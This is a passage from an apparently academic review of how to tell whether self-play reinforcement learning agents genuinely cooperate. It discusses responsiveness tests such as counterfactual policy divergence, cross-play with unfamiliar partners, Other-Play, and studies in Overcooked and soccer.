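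Two copies of one policy are more like close relatives. West and colleagues explain that natural selection can favour helping relatives, even when it harms the helper, because they carry the same genes. If one network learns from the results of both copies, a move that loses one copy 1 point and gains the other 3 is a net gain of 2. Training will tend to keep that move even if each copy has its own reward, and on the payoff account that is altruism. Responsiveness is harder to establish with copies, because their actions can fit together even if neither observes the other. The same rule may send one forward and the other back because they stand in different places. Each copy also contains both roles from the start, which again is not evidence for or against commitment.

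With a centralised controller, it is unclear that more than one agent exists. The payoff account needs a recipient with a payoff of its own, and the other two need a second party to respond to or support. A person who catches a ball coordinates both hands, but nobody would say that the left hand cooperates with the right. A drone that takes every decision from the controller is also less clearly a participant than the child at the station. Both carry out part of a plan they do not represent, but the child, unlike the drone, has wishes of her own and could wander off. Where drones make some decisions themselves, as in drone volleyball, they can cooperate only in those decisions.

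### Does the word "genuine" add anything?

A sceptic may say that agents do whatever raised their reward in training, so calling some of that behaviour "genuine" cooperation adds nothing to the description.

Reward explains why training produced the behaviour, but not the mechanism behind it. Biologists likewise separate a behaviour's survival value from its mechanism, a distinction West and colleagues insist on. For example, two policies may have earned identical rewards by switching roles, one in response to its teammate and the other in response to the ball, but they will behave differently as soon as the teammate does something unusual.

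Tomasello and colleagues describe a child walking towards a closed box with her new scissors. She may want the box open, or she may want to cut it open herself. If somebody opens it before she gets there, she will be pleased in the first case and disappointed in the second, although her behaviour until then was the same in both.

The sceptic is right that we can drop the word "genuine" once we know what the behaviour depends on. Some parts of the shared-intention account may also be untestable in trained agents. Bratman's followers require the partners to know together that they have a common goal, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would detect this in two neural networks. The rest of the dispute has observable consequences, which the table below lists for five interpretations of a team that switches roles. Under "separate payoffs", each player receives reward only for its own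 points, and training continues because changing the reward has no effect on a policy that is no longer being trained.

| Reading of the role switching | New teammate | Teammate fails | Opponent adapts | Separate payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player plays for itself | Little change | Takes over only where this helps its own score | Each player adjusts alone | Little change |
| Routine that suits familiar teammates | Collisions and gaps | Carries on with its own part | Works until the opponent learns the routine | Lasts only if it pays each player |
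| Trick against the training opponents | Works if the newcomer can play its part | No clear prediction | Advantage disappears | No clear prediction |
| Players respond to each other | Switches follow what the newcomer does | Adjusts to what the teammate still does | Timing changes, but switches still follow the teammate | Costly help fades |
| Players are committed to each other | Supports the newcomer as well | Covers the teammate's job or tries to bring it back into play | Team finds a new division of labour | Helps even at some cost to itself |

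No single column is decisive, because a responsive player may still collide with a newcomer that learned the opposite convention, and a player that chases every ball will seem to cover for a teammate that has broken down. Researchers can check for ball-chasing by comparing what the player does when its teammate has stopped working with what it does when the teammate stands in the same place but is about to play the ball. A player that helps should take over only when the teammate has stopped working.

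The payoff account and Bratman's account can also lead to different conclusions from the same result. If help that lowers the helper's own score fades once payoffs are separate, training had preserved that help because it raised the teammate's score, so the original behaviour was cooperative on the payoff account. On Bratman's account, the same result would be evidence that the players were never committed to supporting each other.

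Researchers cannot run the usual new-teammate test on a team with a centralised controller, because no teammate has its own policy to replace. They would first have to let an outside policy fly one of the drones. The test would then show whether the controller can work with another agent, not whether its own drones had been cooperating.

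## How can one measure whether teammates respond to one another?

Two players who both watch the ball can look well coordinated even if neither responds to the other. A test of responsiveness therefore has to separate what a player does because of its teammate from what it would have done anyway. Two DeepMind soccer studies, from 2019 and 2021, applied an unusually wide range of such tests to agents trained against one another. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added comparisons with random partners and tests from information theory.

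### Match statistics

The simplest approach is to record what players do during ordinary matches. In the 2019 study, Liu and colleagues tracked how fast their two-a-side players moved towards the ball, how often teammates were at least 5 metres apart and how often they passed. They counted a pass when two teammates kicked the ball one after the other. Early in training, the players ran straight at the ball and bunched together. Later they chased it less and spread out. The overall frequency of passes hardly changed, but passes over more than 10 metres became much more common.

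Some long passes may be lucky, since players who learn to kick harder will sometimes reach a teammate by chance. But harder kicking alone should also have led to more long interceptions, and these did not become more common. By the end, long passes were as frequent as long interceptions, although a kicker has only one teammate and two opponents who might get to the ball. This suggests that the players were aiming their kicks or moving to receive them, but it doesn't show which.

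In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play football with simulated human bodies that can fall over. The agents first learned to move by imitating recordings of human players, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and then spent six weeks learning to play two against two. The researchers measured division of labour as the share of time that exactly one player on a team was within 2 metres of the ball. This share fell during the first day of training, as both teammates learned to chase the ball, and later rose above 0.85. By then, 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than 10 metres.

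No reward encouraged the players to spread out or pass, so these habits must have developed because they, or something else that came with them, helped to win matches. When the researchers added rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for controlling space, most of the statistics stayed about the same and the teams played somewhat worse.

A high score for division of labour is weak evidence that teammates respond to each other. Two players who each stay in their own half of the pitch would also score well, because the ball is usually in only one half.

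### Passing probes

A probe is a test situation that researchers set up so that one response is clearly useful. In the 2019 probe, one player has the ball, both opponents stand in front of it in the centre, and its teammate waits on the left or the right. Liu and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each position of the teammate and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds. They compared two snapshots of the same agent:

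| Training steps | Passes, for the two teammate positions | Interceptions, for the two teammate positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

The improvement is large, but these counts are not success rates, because an episode can contain more than one pass. In one recorded episode, the teammate passed the ball straight back. A pass also requires only one of the two players to respond to the other. If the player with the ball always kicked it to the same place, a quick teammate could still collect it. The 31 passes early in training may have happened in a similar way, since the researchers describe the agent at that stage as always trying to dribble.

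The humanoid study used a probe that isolates the passer. It checks whether the ball's sideways movement is towards the wing where the receiver starts. The receiver is equally likely to start on either wing, so a passer that ignores it should score about 50%. The score dropped below 50% early in training and later rose to about 60%.

A score of 60% is modest, since a passer would reach it by ignoring the receiver in 80% of episodes and kicking to the correct side in the other 20% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6). The early scores are also informative, because they show whether the passer tends to kick towards its teammate or away from it. A measure of dependence alone would give the same result for a passer that kicks towards its teammate 60% of the time and one that kicks away 60% of the time.

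Liu and colleagues also examined the humanoid players' value functions, which estimate future reward. The pass-value correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether an agent's value function predicts more reward from scoring when the ball travels towards the receiver than when it travels away. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training and reached 0.2 to 0.4 by the end, for both passer and receiver. The agents had therefore learned to associate a teammate's possession with goals, though not strongly.

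### Counterfactual policy divergence

Instead of setting up a whole situation, researchers can change one thing that an agent observes and see whether its choice of action changes. Liu and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 under the name counterfactual policy divergence. To apply it to a teammate's position:

1. Take a moment from a match and record the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions.
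2. Replace the teammate's position in the observation with another valid position, and leave the ball and the other players where they are.
3. Record the new action probabilities.
4. Measure how far they differ from the original ones.
5. Repeat this with other positions (the 2019 study used ten at each step) and other moments, and take the average.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In the notation of the humanoid study, slightly simplified, s is the original state of the game, s′ is the same state with object b moved, and φ(s) is what the player observes:

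$$\mathrm{CPD}(\pi, b) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \phi(s'))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \phi(s))\big)\right]\right]$$

The two players and the loose ball from the earlier example show what the number means. Suppose a player that is nearer to the ball chases it with probability 0.9. We then move its teammate even closer to the ball, and the probability drops to 0.1. The divergence is:

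$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.76$$

If the player considered only the ball, the probability would stay at 0.9 and the divergence would be zero. The method can therefore distinguish players that respond to each other from those that only respond to the same ball, which match statistics cannot do.

In the 2019 study, the ball's position affected the policy more than any player's position did. The other players began to influence the policy more after about 5 billion training steps, when the agents also started to spread out. A teammate's position then affected the policy more than either opponent's did, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps. The researchers concluded that agents learn to make use of a teammate before they learn to pay attention to opponents.

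The humanoid players developed in a similar way. After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed the policy 40 times as much as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. By the end of training, the ball's influence was less than 5 times that of the teammate and 10 times that of either opponent.

The method is harder to use on agents with memory, because a sudden change in a teammate's position contradicts the agent's earlier observations. In 2019, the researchers therefore tested only an agent without memory. For the humanoid players, which have memory, they measured the divergence on the first time step of a match. This avoids the contradiction but leaves out any adjustment a player makes after observing its teammate for a while.

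Moving a teammate to a random alternative position can also distort the measurement, because it can produce scenes that rarely occur in a match, such as a player standing far from a ball it has just kicked. A network may react strongly to such a scene simply because it is unfamiliar. Even a response to a realistic scene need not be cooperative, since opponents' positions also change the policy, and a teammate's position would change it even if the player were only avoiding a collision.

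The two studies also differ in who the teammate was. In the 2019 study, all four players came from the population, so each had many teammates during training. In the humanoid study, the two players on a team were always copies of one policy. The researchers collected the match statistics against 13 evaluation agents that they had kept out of training, and drew the defenders in the probe from the same group. The results therefore show how the humanoid players behaved against unfamiliar opponents, but only when paired with a copy of themselves.

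### What an agent represents about its teammate

A player that responds to its teammate needs some internal record of what the teammate is doing. Liu and colleagues looked for one by training simple classifiers to predict facts about the match, some from the humanoid agents' memory and others from the raw observations. The classifiers trained on memory were better at telling whether the teammate was the player closest to the ball. The agents' training had apparently made this fact more accessible, as one would expect if they used it to decide who should go for the ball.

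Whether the teammate had fallen over was harder to read from memory than from the raw observations. The researchers suggest that a teammate's fall may matter less to the agents' behaviour. This is weak evidence against the idea that the agents were committed to supporting each other, because a committed partner would need to notice when its teammate has fallen.

To learn whether an agent uses a fact stored in its memory, researchers have to change the fact and observe the effect, because a fact can be readable from memory without influencing what the agent does. This test is called a concept intervention. It is easiest when the policy first estimates named facts, such as each player's position, and then chooses its action from those estimates alone. A researcher can overwrite the estimate of the teammate's position while leaving the real teammate where it is. If the team then plays worse,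 the agent was relying on that estimate.

The same procedure could help to find an idle teammate. Suppose the team scores fewer goals when the researcher overwrites what player A records about player B, but not when the researcher overwrites what B records about A. Then A relies on B, but B does not rely on A. If overwriting everything B records doesn't affect the score, B is probably contributing very little. The team's win rate can easily fail to reveal an idle player when its teammate is strong enough to win alone.

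### Comparison with a random partner

Another way to find out whether players gain from each other is to replace one of them with a partner that moves at random. The difficulty is that a random partner is also a bad player, so the team will do worse even if the remaining player never took any notice of its teammate. Atif and colleagues correct for this in their hunting game. Let C(A, B) be the number of captures per step by two trained predators, and let R stand for a random one. The gain from hunting together is:

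$$C(A,B) - C(A,R) - C(R,B) + C(R,R)$$

Suppose two random predators together make 1 capture per 100 steps, and a random predator paired with either trained predator makes 4 in total. Each trained predator then adds 3 captures, so two trained predators hunting independently should make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. If they make 9, the extra 2 come from being paired with each other.

On the smaller of two grids, the researchers tested 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. In 20 of them, the trained predators were both close to a captured prey more often than random predators were, a possible sign of teamwork, but in 21 they were less often on opposite sides of the prey. The pair captured more than its members' separate contributions would predict in only 2 combinations, and both gains disappeared when the predators always took their best move instead of moving at random 10% of the time. As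 Atif and colleagues point out, two predators that each chase the nearest prey would often end up in the same place. One predator could make a capture alone in this game, so the pair also had less need to learn a better strategy.

Even a clear gain would not prove that the predators respond to each other. A prey that flees from one predator may run into the other, as in the selfish explanation of chimpanzee hunting.

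### Tests from information theory

When researchers can record a team's actions but cannot change what its members observe, they can still measure the statistical dependence between those actions. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one player's move helps to predict another's. Small samples produce some mutual information by chance, so researchers shuffle the data to break the connection between the players, recalculate the mutual information and subtract the result from the original value.

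This correction doesn't remove the effect of a shared cue. Two drones that watch the ball and ignore each other will make related moves, because both react to the same ball. Shuffling one drone's moves in time removes that relation, so the difference between the real and shuffled moves looks like coordination. Atif and colleagues ran into this problem with their measure, which rose whenever both predators reacted to the same situation. When several actions seemed equally good, some predators on the larger grid always took the first on their list, a move to the right. In all 12 comparisons, their moves were more closely related than those of predators that broke ties at random, yet none of these teams met the study's criteria for coordination.

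A more elaborate approach is partial information decomposition. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose it as a general standard for claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. For two players X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, it divides the information that the players' actions carry about the outcome into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

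Redundant information (Red) is available from either player alone, unique information (Un) is available from only one of them, and synergy (Syn) is information available only from both together. Under one proposal, a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergy about outcomes that matter to the task.

However, synergy does not require the players to respond to each other. Suppose each of two players tosses a fair coin to decide whether to chase the ball, and the team gets the ball if exactly one of them chases. The two choices together determine the result, though neither helps to predict it alone. The pair therefore has one bit of synergy, which comes from the rules of the game, since neither player responds to the other.

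*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) addresses a version of this problem. Its agents were language models steered with prompts, not trained by self-play, but the tests could also be used on self-play agents. In each group, ten agents named whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. They could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to this feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so it helps if they adjust by different amounts.

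Riedl tested whether two agents' current guesses predict their next ones better together than separately. The shared feedback could produce such synergy on its own, because it depends on everyone's guesses and everyone reacts to it, so he used several baselines. One kind of shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round to remove any lasting roles. Another reordered the guesses in time to break the alignment between agents. He also simulated agents that follow the feedback mechanically and never coordinate, and tested whether any synergy remained after removing what the simulated agents' behaviour could explain.

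The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The table gives the p-values from a version of the analysis that sorted guesses into three categories, where a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of synergy:

| Prompt | After removing steady trends over time | After removing mechanical feedback-following |
|---|---|---|
| Game instructions only | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
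| Instructions and a persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and advice to consider what others might guess | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Groups that were not advised to think about others show synergy only with the first baseline, while groups that were given this advice show it only with the second. Riedl considers the second baseline stricter and closer to what he wants to measure, and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. His preference is reasonable, because following the feedback is not coordination. Still, which groups count as coordinating depends entirely on the choice of baseline.

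The evidence is also weaker for single groups than for all groups pooled. Riedl tested whether the whole group's error was more predictable than its members' guesses could explain. About 3.5% of groups reached significance, below the roughly 5% expected by chance. The pooled result was highly significant, so Riedl can argue that synergy exists somewhere among the groups, but the test could hardly identify a particular team as coordinated. The three prompts also did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target.

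Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what to count as a part, which outcome to predict and over what time span, or how to define redundancy. The last choice is unavoidable because the decomposition has four unknowns and only three equations. They recommend justifying these choices and checking whether the result holds under different ones.

### Responding to an unfamiliar teammate

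Interventional measures such as counterfactual policy divergence give the most direct evidence that a player responds to its teammate, because the researcher moves only the teammate. But the response may be useful only with a teammate that follows the same convention.

Suppose one player of the ball-chasing game learned that the nearer player chases, and another learned in a separate training run that the farther one does. Each player's choice depends completely on where its teammate stands, so both have a high divergence. If they play on the same team, both chase the ball when the first player is nearer to it, and the chance of scoring is 0.3. When the first player is farther away, neither chases, and the chance is 0.1. If the two cases are equally common, the team scores with probability 0.2, compared with 0.6 for either player alongside the teammate it trained with.

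## Does the teamwork survive a change of teammates?

One player learned that whichever teammate is nearer the ball should chase it, and another learned that the farther one should. Each does well with the teammates it trained with, but together they score only 0.2. This failure doesn't show up in matches with their training partners, so researchers test for it with cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs as teammates. Any opponents should stay the same, so that a change in the score must come from the new teammate.

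### Cross-play and joint-policy correlation

A cross-play test has three steps:

1. Run the same training several times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices.
2. Pair player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, and record each pair's average score in a table.
3. Compare the diagonal of the table, which holds the pairs that trained together, with the remaining entries, which hold the mismatched pairs.

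Lanctot and colleagues turned this comparison into a single figure in 2017. If D is the mean score of the pairs that trained together and O is the mean score of the mismatched pairs, the proportional loss is:

$$\frac{D - O}{D}$$

The effect behind this loss is called joint-policy correlation. Suppose two players have to cover both sides of a court. They score 1 if they go to different sides and 0 if they go to the same side. In training run A, player 1 learns to go left and player 2 to go right. In run B, they learn the opposite.

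| | Player 2 from run A (goes right) | Player 2 from run B (goes left) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A (goes left) | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 from run B (goes right) | 0 | 1 |

Here D is 1 and O is 0, so the loss is 100%, although both runs found a perfect solution.

Two runs are too few for a reliable test. If each run settles on one of the two conventions at random, two runs have a 50% chance of settling on the same one, which makes the loss zero. With five runs, the chance that all settle on the same one drops to about 6%. The result also depends on the mix of conventions. If five of ten runs learn each convention, every run is compatible with four of the other nine, and the loss is 56%.

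Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to pairs of independent learners in simple games on a grid. Each agent saw only part of the map. The scores below are the two players' rewards added together:

| Game | Trained together | Mismatched | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
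| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

On a third laser-tag map, of middle size, they report a loss of 62.5%, although the averages they print work out at 60.7%.

The laser-tag results are weaker evidence about teamwork than they look, because players score by hitting each other with a beam of light. They are opponents, so a lower total means less tagging. In the path-finding game, both agents earned a point when both had reached their destinations, and the loss from changing partners was tiny. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this game did not require coordination. Their results show that agents can overfit to the policies they trained with, but not that teammates had formed incompatible conventions.

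Training agents against mixtures of other policies, in a parallel version of policy-space response oracles, reduced the loss to 15% on the largest laser-tag map. Pairs that had trained together scored slightly less than before (18.72), but mismatched pairs improved from 5.71 to 15.90.

A cross-play table can also reveal which policies share a convention. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, group policies that get similar scores with the same partners. In an earlier version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues give an exact definition. Write J(π, π′) for the score of policies π and π′ as teammates. Two policies follow the same convention if

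$$J(\pi, \pi') \ge \min\big(J(\pi,\pi),\, J(\pi',\pi')\big) - \epsilon$$

and different conventions if

$$J(\pi, \pi') \le \min\big(J(\pi,\pi),\, J(\pi',\pi')\big) - \delta,$$

where ε is a small tolerance and δ is a larger gap. Two conventions can therefore be equally good and still be incompatible. Some pairs may fall between the two limits, and the researchers warn that trained policies do not always divide into neat groups.

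### Why "the nearer one goes" transfers and "player 1 goes" does not

Whether a convention works with a newcomer depends largely on what the convention refers to. In one version of the ball-chasing example, a lone chaser scores with probability 0.6 if it is the nearer player and 0.5 if it is the farther one.

A team in which player 1 always chases scores with probability 0.55. It would do equally well if player 2 always chased instead, because the numbering is arbitrary. Each training run settles on one of these rules by chance. If we pair players from two runs that settled on different rules, either both chase and the team scores with probability 0.3, or neither does and the probability is 0.1. The average is 0.2, which is 64% lower than when both players follow the same rule.

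The rule "the nearer one goes" scores 0.6, while the opposite rule, "the farther one goes", scores only 0.5. The higher score favors the first rule in every training run. If all the runs produce players that follow it, players from different runs can be swapped without lowering the score, as long as they can see the ball and each other.

This makes transfer likely but doesn't guarantee it. A training run can get stuck with the worse rule, "the farther one goes", because neither player gains by changing alone once the team has learned it.

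### Other-Play

Swapping the players' labels turns "player 1 goes" into "player 2 goes" without changing the game, so the two options are symmetric. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to train agents that do not rely on arbitrary choices between symmetric options. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without time to learn its habits.

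"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates how self-play agents can fail with new partners, using a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine better levers and score 1 with each other. Agents from separate runs have only a 1 in 9 chance of choosing the same one, so their expected score is about 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, which is easy to agree on because there is only one of it, but ordinary self-play would never teach them to choose it.

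Other-Play changes the training objective. Let Φ be the set of symmetries of the game, and φ(π²) the second player's policy after relabelling by a symmetry φ. Training then maximises the average score over random relabellings:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Each agent sees a differently relabelled version of the game in every training episode, so a policy that picks one particular 1-point lever matches its partner one time in nine. No other lever pays 0.9, so relabelling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever, and a policy that picks it always scores 0.9.

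Other-Play also applies to the two-sided court, where mirroring swaps left and right but changes nothing else. If player 1 always goes left and player 2 always goes right, mirroring one player's view sends both to the same side, so the team averages only 0.5 across mirrored and unmirrored games. If the players start on different sides, "take the side you are on" scores 1 in both cases. Other-Play therefore favours the second rule, which would also work with a stranger.

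Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from each other. Agents trained with Other-Play scored higher than ordinary self-play agents when paired with partners from separate training runs. In preliminary tests, they also did better with human players.

The method requires researchers to know the game's symmetries in advance, and its theory assumes that the partner also trained to play with strangers. Sriraman and colleagues object that people often don't play that way, because they follow habits from past experience even when a more obvious choice exists.

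### Overcooked, human partners and Fictitious Co-Play

The cooking game Overcooked became a standard test of teamwork with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks share a small kitchen and have to put onions in a pot, fetch a dish and serve the soup. They can divide these jobs in several ways, and they can easily block each other.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used the game to study how agents coordinate with people. They built a model of human play from recorded games and trained an agent to cooperate with it. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *POPGEN* as evidence that training with human-like partners carries over to real people.

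Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021 as an alternative to using recordings of human play, which are not always available. They trained several self-play agents from different seeds and saved copies of each at different stages of training. A new agent then learned to play with all of these copies. Agents from different seeds follow different conventions, and the early copies stand in for less skilled partners.

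Both methods change how agents train, so their success does not show that ordinary self-play teams can work with unfamiliar teammates. If anything, it suggests that researchers needed more than self-play to produce this ability.

### A self-play team with unfamiliar cooks

In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested how self-play teams in Overcooked cope with new partners. They trained agents in 12 runs with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for cooperative agents, and then paired them with ten partners they had not trained with. Four of these partners had learned by reinforcement learning, four had learned by imitating demonstrations, and two followed hand-written rules and could cook competently.

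The MAPPO agents scored 18.49 with the teammates they had trained with and 2.99 with the held-out partners, a drop of 84%. For comparison, Luo and Li also paired the held-out partners with the same agents before any training, and did the same for Disco103, a learning rule that a computer had discovered in single-player games:

| Average score | MAPPO | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| After training, with own teammate | 18.49 | 2.81 |
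| Before training, with held-out partners | 12.80 | 13.34 |
| After training, with held-out partners | 2.99 | 9.96 |
| Before training, with the two scripted partners | 63.46 | 64.01 |
| After training, with the two scripted partners | 11.48 | 47.24 |

On average, training therefore made both kinds of agent worse partners for strangers. This is because a trained MAPPO agent got in the way of the scripted partners, which were evidently doing the cooking themselves. As the last two rows show, they earned over 60 points alongside an agent that had learned nothing.

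The scripted partners also account for nearly all of the points in the averages. They are two of the ten partners, so their score of 63.46 contributes 12.69 of the overall 12.80. The other eight scored close to zero with an untrained agent and, by the same arithmetic, averaged only about 0.9 with a trained one. They may have been too unskilled to deliver much soup with anyone. The fall from 18.49 to 2.99 therefore doesn't cleanly measure lost coordination, because the new partners differed in skill as well as in convention. The sharp drop in score with the scripted partners is stronger evidence that the agents had learned habits that do not suit other competent cooks.

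Luo and Li attribute the failure to collisions. With held-out partners, the trained MAPPO agents spent 28% of the time bumping into their partner or blocking it, up from about 10% before training. But with the scripted partners, where the score fell most, this share rose by only 8 percentage points, so other habits probably contributed.

They also conclude that Disco103 keeps its behaviour more flexible. The table suggests another explanation, that the agents trained with Disco103 had not learned much teamwork. These agents delivered a soup in only 9% of episodes with their own teammates, and an agent that has learned little may also have fewer habits that interfere with an unfamiliar teammate.

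Training lasted only 262,160 steps according to the text, or 92,160 according to one table's caption, and even the MAPPO teams delivered a soup in fewer than half of their episodes. The experiment shows that a self-play team can form harmful habits before it has mastered the game, but not whether a fully trained team would keep them.

### Separating individual skill from mutual fit

Luo and Li also measured where a team's improvement comes from. Let $J_{00}$ be the score of an agent and its partner before training and $J_{11}$ their score afterwards. $J_{10}$ is the score of the trained agent with the untrained partner, and $J_{01}$ is the reverse. The team's improvement then has three parts:

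$$J_{11} - J_{00} = (J_{10} - J_{00}) + (J_{01} - J_{00}) + (J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00})$$

The first part is what the trained agent adds by itself, the second is what its partner adds, and the third is the extra gain when both have trained. The third part has the same form as the formula for the two hunting predators, but with untrained policies in place of random ones.

In a navigation task where each agent has to reach a goal, teams trained briefly with Disco103 improved by 1.066 points. But when the trained agent had an untrained partner, it did 0.119 points worse than before training. The team's whole improvement therefore came from the partner's progress and from how well the two worked together.

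A large third part does not prove that the agents have a private convention, because real cooperation would also make it large. A good pass is worth little unless a teammate receives it. Finding out whether the fit extends beyond the original pair requires testing the agents with held-out partners.

### When the task leaves little to agree on

In navigation, by contrast, agents trained with the same MAPPO algorithm did about as well with held-out partners as with their own teammates. After about a million training steps, they completed the task in 95.0% of episodes with held-out partners and 94.5% with their own teammates.

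These agents' longer training probably doesn't fully explain why their results differ from the cooks'. Luo and Li also tested OPEN, a learned method for adjusting a network during training. After only 131,080 steps, its navigation teams succeeded in 71.1% of episodes with their own teammates and 71.8% with held-out ones. A more likely reason is that each agent in this task has its own goal, so the two don't have to agree on who does what. Lanctot and colleagues gave the same explanation for their path-finding game.

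The learning method matters as well. Disco103 teams completed 67.7% of navigation episodes with their own teammates but only 46.1% with held-out partners, even after the longer training. Completion with held-out partners rose to 56.3% when the training partner learned in a separate copy of the environment and so could not adapt to the agent's habits.

Driving requires much more coordination than this navigation task, but the environment provides many of the conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) began with a policy that imitated human drivers in Boston and adapted it to Singapore by self-play in a simulator, using the city's maps and general information such as traffic density. The share of trips that reached their goal rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training they chose.

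In these tests, a single policy drove all the moving cars, so the success rate alone does not show that cars from separate training runs could share a road. Still, there are two reasons to expect fewer clashes than in Overcooked. The map shows which lane each car should use and in which direction. Wang and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving away from the human driving style it started with, so separate runs that begin with the same policy are less likely to develop different habits.

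In a comparison without the human starting point, self-play from scratch also reached nearly perfect success in Singapore, but the cars moved less like those of human drivers. Copies of one policy could therefore succeed together without driving in a way that people would recognise.

A convention learned from one environment can still fail in another. A policy that learned to drive in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, also kept left in Boston. In one recorded scene, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on. After self-play on the Boston map, the cars kept right and all reached their goals.

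### Learning to work with different partners

Agents can also learn to work with unfamiliar teammates by training with more varied partners. In PopGen, a method by Teiletche and colleagues, a language model describes different styles of play, such as a cook who only brings onions to the pot, and writes a program for each. A new agent, called the cooperator, then learns to work with these programs through reinforcement learning.

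Teiletche and colleagues tested the cooperator in four games with scripted partners it had not trained with. The table shows each cooperator's score with its lowest-scoring partner, averaged over five runs. In the self-play column, the cooperator trained with a set of self-play agents, so its training was already more varied than that of a single team playing only with itself.

| Game | PopGen | Self-play partners | Fictitious Co-Play |
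|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gathering food | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hunting | 1.33 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Overcooked average comes from runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.6, so the cooperator was far from reliable with its worst partner.

The agents' behavior in the kitchen is more informative than the scores. The PopGen cooperator fetched the dish and served the soup when its partner brought the onions, but brought the onions and cooked when its partner took the dish. It switched roles depending on its teammate, and this works even with teammates it has never played with.

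The cooperators trained with self-play partners or Fictitious Co-Play never put an onion in the pot. Teiletche and colleagues traced this to the training partners, most of which concentrated on fetching onions, so the cooperators had no reason to learn that job and could not do it when a new partner left it to them. Adding agents to a population therefore helps only if they play differently from the existing ones. In a separate test, cooperators trained with one or two styles of partner failed completely with at least one new partner, while training with three or more styles greatly improved the worst score.

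All the test partners in this study followed fixed programs, and Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method with people. Real partners can adapt too, but an agent that has trained only with inflexible partners learns to follow whatever convention it meets, even if its partner would switch to a better one.

Sriraman and colleagues designed ConventionPlay to solve this problem. Some of the training partners follow a single convention, while others can adapt to several but not all. The agent has to find out which kind of partner it has and steer that partner towards the best convention they can both follow. The next table compares ConventionPlay with Fictitious Co-Play in games where some conventions earn higher rewards than others. Scores are normalised, and higher is better.

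| Game | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building an object together | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay's advantage is largest with adaptive partners. In the building game, other methods often ended in a deadlock in which each agent waited for the other to commit to a plan. ConventionPlay is a little slower to adapt to inflexible partners. In the matching game, it spent three to six rounds testing whether such a partner might change, while most other methods adapted after one to three.

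Role switching is harder for this method because one of its two ways of finding conventions assumes that any two players with the same convention are compatible. Sriraman and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when teammates need different roles and nothing in the environment indicates who should take which. For example, two volleyball players may agree that one should set and the other attack, and still both go up to attack.

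### People rely on conventions too

Relying on a private convention is not in itself exploitation. People depend on conventions all the time, and a driver from Singapore who mistakenly keeps left in Boston was not exploiting anyone by keeping left at home. As the two ball-chasers show, players can respond closely to their own teammates and still fail with a newcomer. Failure in cross-play therefore does not rule out cooperation between the original teammates, but it does show that their cooperation depends on something the newcomer does not share.

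But people usually handle the mismatch better. Many human conventions are public, so a visitor can learn them in advance. People also notice when a convention isn't working and try another. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others, and may try a few before settling on one.

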